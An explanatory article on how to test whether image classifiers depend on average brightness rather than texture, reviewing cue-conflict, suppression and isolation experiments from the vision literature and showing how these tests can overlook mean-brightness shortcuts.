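# Testing Whether Vision Models Rely on Luminance Cues, and How to Build the Test Images

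## What a luminance cue is and why it can be mistaken for texture

A vision model is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes in the pixel values of an image and returns a label, a description or some other answer. Suppose a clothing company trains one to tell denim from linen, and it gets almost every new photograph right. In this company's photographs, the linen is paler than the denim. A program that averaged all the pixels and answered "linen" above some threshold would do about as well without using the weave at all. Accuracy on those photographs therefore can't show whether the model has learned what the two weaves look like or is relying on brightness.

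To separate luminance cues from texture, the tester changes an image's brightness and pattern independently and records which change affects the model's answers. Describing these tests requires fairly exact terms, because "bright", "contrast" and "texture" all have looser everyday meanings.

### The basic terms

Luminance is the physical light intensity of an image region as displayed, weighted by the eye's sensitivity to each wavelength. A network instead receives encoded pixel values, which are a nonlinear function of light intensity, so doubling the light does not double the pixel value. Two regions with the same mean pixel value can therefore differ in mean luminance. To convert their camera's pixel values back into light, Johnson, Kingdom and Baker (2005), in *Spatiochromatic statistics of natural scenes*, had to photograph six grey papers of measured luminance and fit a curve. The worked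 examples below use pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, because the network computes with them.

A luminance cue is a difference in average brightness between regions, images or classes that is enough to solve the task, such as linen being paler than the other materials.

Contrast is how much brightness varies around its average. Michelson contrast is the maximum brightness minus the minimum, divided by their sum; RMS contrast is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A row of pixels alternating between 0.4 and 0.6 has a contrast of 0.2 on either measure, and a row alternating between 0.1 and 0.9 has a contrast of 0.8. Spatial frequency is how finely brightness varies across the image, usually measured in cycles per image. The threads of a weave have high spatial frequencies, while a difference between a pale left half and a dark right half has the lowest.

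Texture is harder to define than luminance. *Using Filter Banks in Convolutional Neural Networks for Texture Classification* (2016) points out that computer vision has no generally accepted definition, though most people in the field agree that a textured region repeats itself and obeys some statistical regularity. The working definition here is a pattern whose local statistics stay roughly the same across a region. *Visual Perception of Texture*, Landy and Graham's review of research on human vision, gives the example of zebras standing in front of one another. Neighbouring animals have the same colours and the same average luminance. Along the border between two of them, black sometimes meets white, white sometimes meets black, and in places black meets black, leaving no local edge. People still see a smooth, continuous outline, apparently because the stripes on the two sides are oriented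 differently.

Luminance can be mistaken for texture partly because average brightness is itself a statistic of a region. Under a loose definition of texture, pale linen and dark linen have different textures. A luminance test requires a stricter definition, in which texture is the pattern of variation around the average and excludes the average itself.

A first-order cue is a difference that one linear filter can detect, such as a difference in mean pixel value. A second-order cue is a difference in contrast, orientation or another pattern statistic between regions with the same mean, which a linear filter spanning both regions misses. "Second-order" has other meanings in the older literature. Landy and Graham warn that some authors use it for the second filtering stage of a model and others for a polynomial of degree two. Johnson and colleagues remark that a statistician might call the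 same stimuli fourth-order, since telling two textures apart means comparing at least four image points.

A shortcut is a simple cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is meant to test. Whether brightness counts as one depends on the model's purpose. If the company only sorts its own stock under its own lamps, paleness is good evidence of linen. Paleness becomes a shortcut once someone claims that the model recognises weaves, or deploys it in a warehouse with different lighting.

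Preference is also easy to confuse with reliance. Preference is which cue the model follows when two disagree, and it can be tested by checking whether the model classifies dark linen as denim. Reliance is how much accuracy drops when a cue is removed, which can be tested by giving both fabrics the same average brightness and counting the new errors. A model might follow brightness whenever the cues disagree, yet lose only a few points of accuracy when the brightness difference is removed, because the weave is enough to tell the fabrics apart. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes this point about shape and texture, noting that images with conflicting cues show which cue dominates the final decision, but the other cue may still be present in the network's intermediate layers.

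### Why a linear filter misses some borders

A linear filter multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The simplest filter for detecting a border between a left and a right region gives equal positive weights to the right-hand pixels and equal negative weights to the left-hand ones, so its output is the right mean minus the left mean. If every left pixel is 0.4 and every right pixel is 0.6, the output is 0.2 and the filter detects the step.

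Now suppose the left pixels alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 and the right pixels between 0.1 and 0.9. The border is easy to see because the right side has much higher contrast, but the filter returns 0 because both sides have a mean of 0.5.

Whatever its weights, a linear filter's average output is the weighted sum of the average pixel values, so if that average is 0.5 everywhere, the average output is also the same everywhere. A fine filter that matches the alternation responds more strongly on the right, but its positive and negative outputs cancel over any sizeable area. Landy and Graham show this with a border between vertical and horizontal texture elements, where the mean response of a vertical filter is identical on both sides and only the variability of the response differs. *Encoding and estimation of first- and second-order binocular disparity in natural images* (Hibbard, Goutcher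 and Hunter, 2016) describes the same failure for noise whose contrast rises and falls in broad vertical bands, which barely affect a linear filter of the same width and orientation.

The comparison works if a nonlinear step comes before the averaging. This step takes each pixel's difference from the mean and drops the sign, which is called rectification. The left pixels all differ from the mean of 0.5 by 0.1 and the right pixels all differ by 0.4, so the mean absolute deviations are 0.1 and 0.4, and their difference is 0.3.

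The table applies both calculations to four cases, always subtracting left from right.

| Case | Left pixels | Right pixels | Difference of means | Difference of mean absolute deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain brightness step | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Contrast border | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Coarser and brighter fabric on the right | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
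| One fabric, right half in shadow | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.3 | −0.25 | −0.05 |

The third row shows a simple case of the company's problem. Either number alone gives the right answer, so we can't tell from a correct answer which of them the model computed. The last row shows how the rectified measure can mislead. A shadow that halves the light also halves the deviations, so the measure differs between the two sides even though the cloth is the same. (The halving is exact for light intensities but only approximate for encoded values.) Dividing each deviation by the local mean removes this difference, giving 0.2 on both sides.

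### The filter-rectify-filter model and its convolutional form

Vision scientists know the three steps of fine filtering, rectification and coarse filtering as the filter-rectify-filter model. In symbols,

R = g ∗ r(h ∗ I)

where I is the image, h a fine filter that picks out texture elements, r the rectifier, g a coarse filter that compares regions, and ∗ stands for convolution, which means sliding the filter across the image and taking the weighted sum at every position. The rectifier can be the absolute value, the square, or a function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A full model runs many fine filters in parallel, at different orientations and sizes, and adds up the results.

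The model came out of a long argument about why some textures separate at a glance and others don't. In the 1970s the psychologist Béla Julesz proposed that people tell textures apart by the joint statistics of pairs, and later triplets, of grey levels, but counterexamples turned up each time. He then proposed a list of elementary features, called "textons", such as line endings and crossings. Landy and Graham object that nobody ever made clear how to compute such features from an actual image, a problem filters did not have. A region of X's stands out among L's, while a region of T's does not. This looked like good evidence for features until Bergen and Adelson showed in 1988 that filters tuned only to size could explain it. When they enlarged the X's to even out the dominant spatial frequencies, the region became hard to see. So many similar models followed that in 1991 Chubb and Landy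 called theirs the "back pocket model", the one researchers pull out for every new texture effect.

Hibbard and colleagues review recordings from cats and monkeys in which single neurons responded both to ordinary luminance gratings and to gratings made of contrast changes, roughly as the model predicts. It is still unclear whether any neuron responds only to second-order cues, partly because experimenters usually use first-order stimuli to find the cells they record from.

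A convolutional network has the same parts in the same order. Its first layer is a bank of small linear filters. A ReLU then keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The second layer filters the result again, over a wider area of the image.

Two channels in the first layer are enough for the 0.4/0.6 example. One computes half of each pixel minus half of its right-hand neighbour, and the other computes the same thing with opposite signs. Each channel's output alternates between −0.1 and 0.1 on the left side of the image, and between −0.4 and 0.4 on the right. After the ReLU zeroes the negative values, one channel is positive wherever the other is zero, so the two add up to 0.1 on the left and 0.4 on the right, except at the single position where the filter straddles the border. A second-layer filter that subtracts the left side's average from the right side's then outputs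 0.3. One channel alone would also work, but the output would be only 0.15, because its averages are 0.05 and 0.2.

The ReLU is necessary here. Landy and Graham note that two linear filters in a row are equivalent to a single linear filter, and a single linear filter misses this border. It also matters that the first filter's weights sum to zero. Because the two weights cancel, adding 0.05 to every pixel on the right leaves the 0.3 unchanged. If they didn't cancel, the filter would let some of the added brightness through.

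DiMattina and Baker (2019), in *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, wrote the model as a small neural network with a fixed first stage, and fitted the second-stage weights to people's answers about which way a contrast border tilted. For borders at 45 degrees, the fitted weights were nearly constant within each region and changed abruptly at the border, so observers were using the whole of both regions, much as an ideal observer would. *Self-Supervised Learning of a Biologically-Inspired Visual Texture Model* (2020) describes a larger version, in which 40 fixed filters and their rectified outputs feed 60 learned convolutional filters.

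Some texture borders can't be detected in a single pass. Landy and Graham describe two textures made from the same two kinds of element, arranged in stripes on one side and in a checkerboard on the other. To detect this border, the model needs another nonlinearity and another filter that is coarser still. Deep networks have more than enough layers for this. Vision transformers start by cutting the image into patches and applying a linear map to each, but they also have nonlinear steps later.

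A modern network can compute second-order cues, but a particular trained network may not. Training adjusts the weights until errors on the training images become rare. If paleness already separates denim from linen, there may be too little error left for the network to learn a more complex cue. The trained model therefore has to be tested, because its architecture alone doesn't determine which cues it uses.

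### Why brightness and texture change together

Mistaking a luminance cue for texture is more than a minor problem because brightness and texture do not vary independently in ordinary photographs. Where two materials meet, they usually differ in both the share of light they reflect and their pattern. A change in a surface's orientation can also alter both brightness and texture, since it changes the shading and tilts the pattern.

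Johnson and colleagues measured how closely changes in luminance and texture coincide in 80 calibrated photographs of forests, lakes, mountains, flowers and fruit. They ran a linear filter, which responds to luminance changes, and a filter-rectify-filter cascade, which responds to texture changes, over each photograph and correlated the two outputs position by position. When they ignored the signs of the responses and compared only their sizes, the correlation averaged 0.38, and it reached 0.62 when the linear filter's spatial frequency was twice that of the coarse second-stage filter. With the signs kept, the correlations lay between 0 and 0.15. Brightness and texture therefore tend to change in the same places, but across natural scenes in general the brighter side does not reliably have the stronger texture.

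That second finding may not hold within a training set, which can be much narrower than natural scenes in general. The set may contain a dozen materials under one set of lamps, and there the direction can be constant, with linen the paler cloth in every picture. The correlation across all scenes explains why a luminance cue is nearly always available, but whether the cue predicts the label depends on the particular collection of images.

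Shadows are the main case in which luminance changes but the material does not, because a shadow changes only the light. A luminance change alone could come from either the light or the material, and Schofield and Kingdom (2014) point out in *Texture Variations Suppress Suprathreshold Brightness and Colour Variations* that a change of colour or texture at the same place helps to show which. Two surfaces that meet can also have the same mean luminance. For *Distinguishing shadows from surface boundaries using local achromatic cues*, DiMattina, Burnham and colleagues (2022) hand-labelled the shadow edges in 47 photographs and compared them with two sets of surface borders. The shadow edges had a median Michelson contrast of 0.51, against 0.30 and 0.33 for the two sets of surface borders, which also included the faintest edges.

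They also trained classifiers to tell shadow edges from surface borders in grey patches of 40 by 40 pixels. A classifier using only two contrast measurements reached nearly 70% accuracy. One using a bank of Gabor filters, which are small oriented wave patterns modelled on cells early in the visual cortex, reached nearly 80%, and a network in the filter-rectify-filter style reached a little above 80%. The network was more sensitive to texture and agreed better with human judgements patch by patch, but it was only slightly more accurate, so two models can differ in how much they use texture and still have almost the same score.

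### Two kinds of luminance boundary

Two regions can differ in brightness in two ways, and the second looks much more like texture. DiMattina and Baker (2021) name both in *Segmenting surface boundaries using luminance cues*. A luminance step boundary is an edge where uniform brightness changes, as at the border of a shadow. A luminance texture boundary separates regions that hold different proportions of light and dark texture elements. For example, where gravel with mostly dark stones meets gravel with mostly pale ones, the average brightness differs, but no sharp line of brightness runs between them.

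Suppose three quarters of the pixels on the left are 0.25 and one quarter are 0.75, with the proportions reversed on the right. The means are 0.375 and 0.625, so a linear filter detects a difference of 0.25. This is a first-order cue, even if it looks like texture. The mean absolute deviation is 0.1875 on both sides, so the rectified comparison that detected the contrast border doesn't detect this one. DiMattina and Baker's version of the model can, because it has separate channels for light and dark spots. In a network, a first-layer channel with a negative bias could serve as a light-spot channel. It would stay at zero unless a spot was clearly lighter than its surroundings, and the second layer would in effect compare the number of light spots on each side.

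DiMattina and Baker tested whether people segment these borders by average brightness. They showed observers discs with different proportions of black and white dots on either side of a diagonal, and asked which way the diagonal ran. At first, the difference in luminance between the two sides predicted the answers well. But when they added equal numbers of matching dots to both sides, accuracy fell even though the luminance difference stayed the same. A one-stage model could still explain this drop if its output were divided by the overall contrast.

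Nine observers judged the dots while ignoring a faint brightness step across the disc. They were right 82.2% of the time without the step and 81.9% of the time with a step at right angles to the dot border. The one-stage model predicted near-chance performance with the right-angled step. The filter-rectify-filter model fitted the data better for all nine observers.

The separation was not perfect. Accuracy rose to 89.4% when the step lay along the dot border and brightened the same side, but was 83.0% when it brightened the opposite side. DiMattina and Baker suggest that the first-stage filters may not quite sum to zero, which would make the texture pathway respond slightly to plain brightness. The best-fitting filters had this imbalance for six of the nine observers. However, DiMattina and Baker could not rule out a separate brightness pathway that contributes at the decision stage.

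The steps in that experiment were much fainter than a cast shadow at midday, with a Michelson contrast of around 0.5%, or 1% in a control condition. *Luminance texture boundaries and luminance step boundaries are segmented using different mechanisms* (DiMattina, 2022) tested borders made from natural textures and, for the dot patterns, used steps well above the threshold of visibility. Again, the steps impaired segmentation only slightly. Observers were also much more sensitive to a given luminance difference when it came from texture than from a uniform step.

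All of this evidence comes from people, and a network trained on photographs may handle the two boundaries differently. The evidence still affects what a tester should count as removing the luminance cue. In the gravel example, adding 0.125 to every left pixel and subtracting 0.125 from every right pixel brings both means to 0.5, but the left side still consists mostly of its darker elements and the right side mostly of its lighter ones. A model that compared averages can no longer distinguish the sides, but one that counted spots lighter than their surroundings still can.

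## Choosing a test: conflict, suppression or isolation of cues

A suppression test weakens one cue, for example by equalising the two sides of the gravel image, and the drop in accuracy shows how much the model depended on that cue. In a conflict test, brightness points to one answer and texture to another, and the tester records which answer the model gives. In an isolation test, the images contain only one cue that the model could use to solve the task.

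Researchers developed most of these methods to find out whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They still disagree, partly because the three designs support different claims and partly because some of the test images have flaws. Both problems also affect tests for luminance, and the published suppression tests can miss a model that uses only average brightness.

### What each design can show

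Suppose the fabric classifier is right on 96% of ordinary photographs, and guessing would give 50%. The tester edits the photographs so that linen and denim have the same average brightness, and accuracy falls to 72%. A suppression test compares this with the original accuracy, and here removing the brightness difference lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points. If the weave is now the only cue left, the same images also serve as an isolation test, which compares the 72% with chance. Accuracy is 22 points above guessing, so the model can use the weave on its own.

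For a conflict test, the tester darkens the linen to the brightness of denim and lightens the denim to the brightness of linen. If the model classifies 80 of 100 such images by brightness, then brightness outweighs weave when the cues disagree by that amount. The model might have classified them by weave if the tester had shifted the brightness half as far. The result also doesn't measure how much the model relies on brightness in ordinary photographs, where the two cues agree.

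A small loss of accuracy under suppression does not show that a model ignores the suppressed cue, because the model may be able to use another cue instead. Suppose a model classifies a photograph correctly whenever at least one of two cues, brightness or weave, is present. Its accuracy stays the same if the tester only equalises the brightness or only scrambles the weave, and drops to 50% when the tester does both. Each single test shows only that the model does not need that cue while the other is present, so a suppression study should include a condition that removes both.

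When a test isolates one cue, low accuracy is harder to interpret than high accuracy. High accuracy means the remaining cue is sufficient for this model, though it doesn't show how the network computes its answer. Low accuracy may mean that the model can't use the cue, or only that the images look too unlike its training photographs.

### The original cue-conflict experiment

The best-known conflict test is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The team started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, clock and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. The texture for an animal was typically a patch of skin or fur. Manufactured objects often have no distinctive surface, so the texture for a bottle, for example, was a picture crowded with bottles. The team kept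 only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, because a conflict would be hard to interpret if the networks couldn't recognise one of the cues.

They then combined the two sets by style transfer, which adjusts an image until its features in a pretrained network match the layout of one picture and the overall statistics of another. These statistics record which features tend to be active together anywhere in the image, so they capture the look of a surface without its layout. One resulting image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The team made 1,280 of the 7,680 possible combinations, five for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category. They left 80 of these out of the scoring because the shape and texture came from the same category.

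The score is the shape bias:

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Here n_s is the number of images on which the answer matches the shape category, and n_t is the number on which it matches the texture category. Answers that match neither are excluded. Ten human observers had an average shape bias of 95.9%. The networks, all trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, had much lower shape biases: 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. When the team trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had replaced each photograph's texture with that of a random painting, its shape bias rose to 81%. The preference for texture therefore came from the training images rather than the architecture.

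Geirhos and colleagues had also run isolation tests. The networks recognised greyscale images of objects about as well as people did, but did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on edge drawings. The networks may have needed texture, or they may have performed badly because the silhouettes and drawings were so different from photographs. The team turned to style transfer because it produces more natural-looking images.

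A luminance version of the score would compare the number of answers that match the brightness cue with the number that match the weave. If linen and denim are the only possible labels, however, every answer matches one cue or the other, even when the model responds to neither. Adding wool and silk to the labels would let the tester see how often that happens.

### Problems with the conflict images and the score

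*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects that style transfer adds texture to the background as well as the object. This favours the texture category, because a convolutional network pools evidence from every position. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports that shape scores rose substantially across 86 networks when the images had no texture outside the object's outline, even though the shapes were unchanged. Removing the background texture raised the scores of ordinary networks by about as much as training on stylised images did.

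In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to fit object silhouettes on a white background. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images, although the team considered them harder to interpret. Part of the measured preference therefore depends on how much of the image the texture covers. A luminance test could favour brightness for the same reason, because darkening a photograph changes every pixel, while the weave may be visible only where the cloth is in focus.

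Style transfer also separates the two cues imperfectly. Burgert and colleagues note that it carried over colour and pieces of contour along with the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, compared networks' accuracy on each class of the conflict images with their accuracy on plain silhouettes and edge drawings. If style transfer preserved shape properly, accuracy on the shape categories should have correlated with both, but it correlated only with accuracy on the edge drawings. Accuracy on the texture categories also correlated with the shape measures, which suggests that some shape had leaked into the texture. For a luminance test, the leaked colour matters more. If the grey of an elephant was transferred with its skin texture, a network that recognised elephants by their grey would be scored as preferring texture.

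Style transfer also doesn't let the experimenter control the strength of each cue. Kim and colleagues show an image of a keyboard with elephant texture in which the keyboard is unrecognisable. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture of conflict images, and average accuracy was 78% for shape but only 42% for texture. People's high shape bias may therefore be partly due to textures they couldn't identify. Burgert and colleagues add that participants in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. But in a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people told to ignore the shape and click on the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. Shape probably does dominate for people, but the reported shape bias of 95.9% is a poor estimate of how strongly.

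Another problem is that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a model recognises either cue. A model that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a model that names them on 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues use this example to argue that a rising score may only mean that a model has become worse at recognising texture.

They found such a case in versions of ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with small perturbations chosen to cause errors. Training with the strongest perturbations of one type raised the conflict score from 0.22 to 0.74. But on separate images that showed shape alone, the same network's sensitivity to shape was 0.43, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary ResNet-50. Its sensitivity to texture was also lower. A developer who looked only at the conflict score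 would have concluded that training had made the network much better at using shape.

The result also depends on which answers the scoring allows. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second for an image with the shape of a cat. If the scoring allows only the test's categories and rabbit is not one of them, the network's answer counts as "cat". Kim and colleagues report that convolutional networks named the shape on 4% of conflict images and the texture on 21% when all labels were available, compared with 20% and 30% with the restricted set. Restricting the labels raises the ratio from a little under 0.20 to 0.22 for the ordinary ResNet-50, but lowers it from 0.90 to 0.74 for the adversarially trained network.

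### Measuring reliance by suppression

Burgert and colleagues argue that a cue may win a conflict merely because it is more salient. They therefore use suppression, with two transformations per cue:

- **Shape:** they cut the image into a grid of patches and either shuffle the patches or rotate each one in place.
- **Texture:** they apply a Gaussian blur, which smooths everything, or a bilateral filter, which smooths fine variation but mostly keeps strong edges.
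- **Colour:** they convert the image to grayscale or shuffle its red, green and blue channels.

To compare networks with people, they chose 50 ImageNet photographs for each of the 16 categories. Twenty participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and picked a category from a grid of written names instead of icons. They disrupted global shape with a 3 by 3 shuffle, local shape with a 6 by 6 shuffle, texture with the bilateral filter and colour with grayscale. The table gives relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

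| Observer or model | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| EfficientNet | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 | 0.987 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
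| Vision transformer (ViT) | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images with captions | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy under the texture filter but only 28% under the fine shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. The same architecture kept 62% under the fine shuffle after a modern training procedure, so training makes a large difference. CLIP came closest to the human results.

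The comparison between shape and texture is less secure than the comparison between models, because the transformations were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained, setting the original image to 1. The 6 by 6 shuffle reduced the shape measure to 0.176, while the bilateral filter reduced the texture measure only to 0.521. The network may have lost less accuracy under the filter partly because about half of the texture remained. Comparing two models under the same transformation avoids this problem.

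Shuffling also leaves visible seams between the patches. As a control, the team copied the seams from a shuffled image onto the intact original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.540 on these overlays and 0.069 on fully shuffled images, while ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.911 and 0.347. Rearranging the patches lowers scores further, but for the older ResNet-50 the seams alone account for much of the loss. The overlays are not a pure control for artefacts, because the lines also interrupt contours.

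Burgert and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Shape, texture and colour depend on one another, so a transformation can weaken one but can't remove it completely or leave the others unchanged. Smoothing may affect a model for reasons unrelated to texture. Some pretrained models may have been trained on similarly altered images, which would make them look less reliant on a cue than they are. The human results come from brief exposures and a small set of categories.

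The way a tester calculates the loss also matters when there are few classes. In the fabric example, 72% divided by 96% is 0.75. But a model that had lost everything and was guessing would still get 50% right, for a relative accuracy of 0.52. For their comparison across datasets, Burgert and colleagues correct for this:

relative accuracy = (A_sup − A_chance) / (A_orig − A_chance)

A_sup is accuracy under suppression, A_orig is the original accuracy, and A_chance is the accuracy of guessing. The fabric model's score is 22/46, or 0.48, and a model that guesses scores 0.

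In that comparison, ResNet-50 models trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape, those trained on medical images more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images more on texture. Reliance also differed between classes within a dataset. Reliance on local shape exceeded reliance on texture for 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but it was unusually low for some, including zebra, corn and stone wall. A tester should therefore report linen and denim separately, because an average could hide that a model needs brightness for only one of them.

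Kim and colleagues criticise this method for not fully accounting for low-level texture cues and for still relying on ratios. The point about ratios is partly right, because a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 20% has the same uncorrected relative accuracy as one that falls from 8% to 2%. But Burgert and colleagues also report the original accuracies, which were between 86% and 96% for the models they compared with people.

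Kim and colleagues also tried the method on versions of ResNet-50 whose training should have encouraged the use of shape. The method showed either a shift towards texture or no significant shift. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Kim and colleagues assume that the training worked as intended and judge the method by preference, whereas Burgert and colleagues set out to measure reliance.

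### Presenting one cue at a time

Kim and colleagues' alternative, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate images. They collected 300 pictures for each of 20 classes. Ten classes, such as hourglass and clock, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry and cheetah, have a distinctive surface. For the shape images, they used a segmentation program to find the object, blurred away its inner texture, and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, they cut patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranged them. They then discarded images that didn't show the intended cue.

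People recognised 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images. With all labels available, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet averaged 46% on the shape images and 63% on the texture images, compared with 4% and 21% for the conflict images. The networks therefore recognise these images much better, although contour drawings are still very different from photographs.

Kim and colleagues score a network by how highly it ranks the correct label. The score for each image is one divided by the rank, so first place scores 1, second place 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. The network's sensitivity to a cue is its average score over the images, which would be about 0.50 for three images with those ranks. They still calculate a preference, by dividing one sensitivity by the sum of the two, but they also report the sensitivities to distinguish a network that uses both cues well from one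 that uses both badly.

The ordinary ResNet-50 was almost equally sensitive to shape (0.56) and texture (0.57), which agrees with Burgert and colleagues' conclusion that the network is not dominated by texture. BagNet-9, which can only combine evidence from windows of 9 by 9 pixels, served as a check on the images. It scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture.

Kim and colleagues' images never put the two cues in conflict, so they don't test preference, although the team uses that term. They test how well a network uses each cue alone, and a network could use both equally well yet always follow the same one when they conflict. The result also depends on the choice of classes. With classes that lacked a distinctive shape or texture, the measured effects of shape-focused training were no longer significant.

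Doshi and colleagues isolate the arrangement of an object's parts. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches, which form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network scores a point only if it classifies both members of a pair correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on about 1 pair in 81.

ResNet-50 got 16.7% of the pairs right. A vision transformer trained on ordinary labels got 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same type trained on images with text, got 77.8%, even though the two transformers had similar accuracy on ImageNet. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so patterns along the seams between patches are not enough to solve the task.

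Training on stylised images, which greatly increases the cue-conflict score, had little or no effect on this one. The two scores correlated at 0.64 across all 86 networks. So a network can come to favour shape in a cue conflict without getting better at using the arrangement of parts. This also weakens the assumption behind Kim and colleagues' comparison with Burgert's method, though their definition of shape includes local contours, and such training might still improve how networks use those.

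The paired design is useful for luminance tests because the two pictures in a pair contain the same pixels in a different order, so they have the same average brightness. A model that used only average brightness would give both pictures the same answer and could never get a whole pair right. In practice the match is slightly inexact because Doshi and colleagues crop the edges of each picture before testing, which removes different parts of the patches in the two arrangements. The design rules out average brightness as an explanation but not the layout of brightness, since the positions of light and dark patches differ between the two pictures.

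### How these tests miss mean brightness

Suppose the pixel-averaging fabric classifier has its threshold at 0.5. A row of linen pixels with values 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 has a mean of 0.6, and a row of denim pixels with values 0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 has a mean of 0.4. The classifier gets both right without using shape, weave or hue.

Shuffling or rotating patches only moves pixels, so the mean and the histogram, which counts how many pixels have each value, stay the same. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the weights add up to one. For example, averaging neighbouring pairs turns the linen row into 0.6 throughout and the denim row into 0.4 throughout, which removes the weave without changing the means. A bilateral filter may shift the mean slightly because its weights depend on the pixel values, but it still keeps large pale areas pale and large dark areas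 dark.

Converting to grayscale removes hue and keeps a weighted sum of the three colour channels. This hardly changes the mean for grey or weakly coloured cloth, but it can for strong colours. For example, a pixel with red at 0.2, green at 0.4 and blue at 0.9 has an average of 0.5 but becomes about 0.40 under a common set of conversion weights. Shuffling the channels leaves their unweighted average unchanged.

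On weakly coloured fabrics, this classifier would therefore have a relative accuracy of about 1 under all six transformations, so it would appear to rely on none of the three cues, although it relies entirely on brightness. On strongly coloured fabrics, the grayscale conversion might cause some errors, which a tester would wrongly attribute to hue.

The four measures that Burgert and colleagues use to check their transformations don't measure brightness directly either. Adding 0.1 to every pixel changes neither the local variance nor the two measures based on edges. It affects the fourth, the share of energy at high spatial frequencies, only because the total energy includes the mean. One of their medical datasets, ChestMNIST, contains only grayscale chest X-rays. Converting these to grayscale does nothing, so the colour test gives no information about how much a model relies on their brightness.

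If a model relies on the layout of light and dark areas, a tester may mistake this for reliance on shape. Suppose a network recognises beaches by a pale upper half and a darker lower half. Shuffling the patches destroys that layout but blurring keeps it, so the network would appear to rely on shape and not on texture. Filtering out the low spatial frequencies would remove the layout and expose the error. Such layouts probably don't explain most of the standard ResNet-50's loss under the fine shuffle, because the 3 by 3 shuffle already breaks up anything as coarse as a bright upper half, and the network still kept 83% of its accuracy.

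Burgert and colleagues also shuffled and smoothed the same images to leave mainly colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 models pretrained on ImageNet almost disappeared. Both operations preserve average brightness, so it can't have been enough to solve those tasks. But the tasks had ten or more classes, and one number is much more likely to separate two fabrics than a hundred kinds of flower. A tester can also convert the shuffled and smoothed images to grayscale, which leaves little besides the distribution of brightness. Accuracy well above chance would then show that this distribution is sufficient, but low accuracy would be inconclusive because the images look so strange.

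A related weakness of the conflict and isolation images is that a model's use of brightness can be mistaken for use of texture. Style transfer copies colour from the texture picture and may copy brightness too. Kim and colleagues rearrange patches without changing their pixel values, and they describe no step that equalises colour or brightness between classes. A high texture score could therefore come partly from the colour and brightness of strawberries. BagNet-9's score of 0.72 doesn't exclude this, since the network could easily average brightness or colour over many small windows.

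The direct remedy is to treat brightness as a separate cue. If the tester shifts every fabric photograph to a mean of 0.5, the averaging classifier can only guess, and its chance-corrected relative accuracy falls from 1 to 0. As with the gravel, a model that counts light spots might still succeed, so this result would apply only to mean brightness, not to every luminance cue.

The table matches the main questions about luminance to a design.

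| Question | Design | What to measure | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cue does the model follow when brightness and texture disagree? | Conflict | Brightness answers, texture answers and answers matching neither, as shares of all images | How much accuracy depends on either cue in ordinary images |
| How much does the model rely on average brightness in ordinary images? | Suppression of mean differences | Accuracy before and after, corrected for chance | Whether it uses brightness when texture is missing |
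| Does the model use brightness and texture as substitutes for each other? | Suppression of each cue separately, then both | Whether the joint loss is much larger than either single loss | Which cue it follows in a conflict |
| Can the model solve the task by texture alone? | Isolation of texture | Accuracy compared with chance | Whether it uses texture when brightness is available |
| Is brightness alone enough for the model? | Isolation of brightness | Accuracy compared with chance | Whether low accuracy comes from the unfamiliar images |
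| Has new training made the model less dependent on brightness? | The same suppression test on both versions | Original accuracy and loss for each version | Whether the new version relies on texture or on some other cue |

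## Building images in which texture and luminance vary separately

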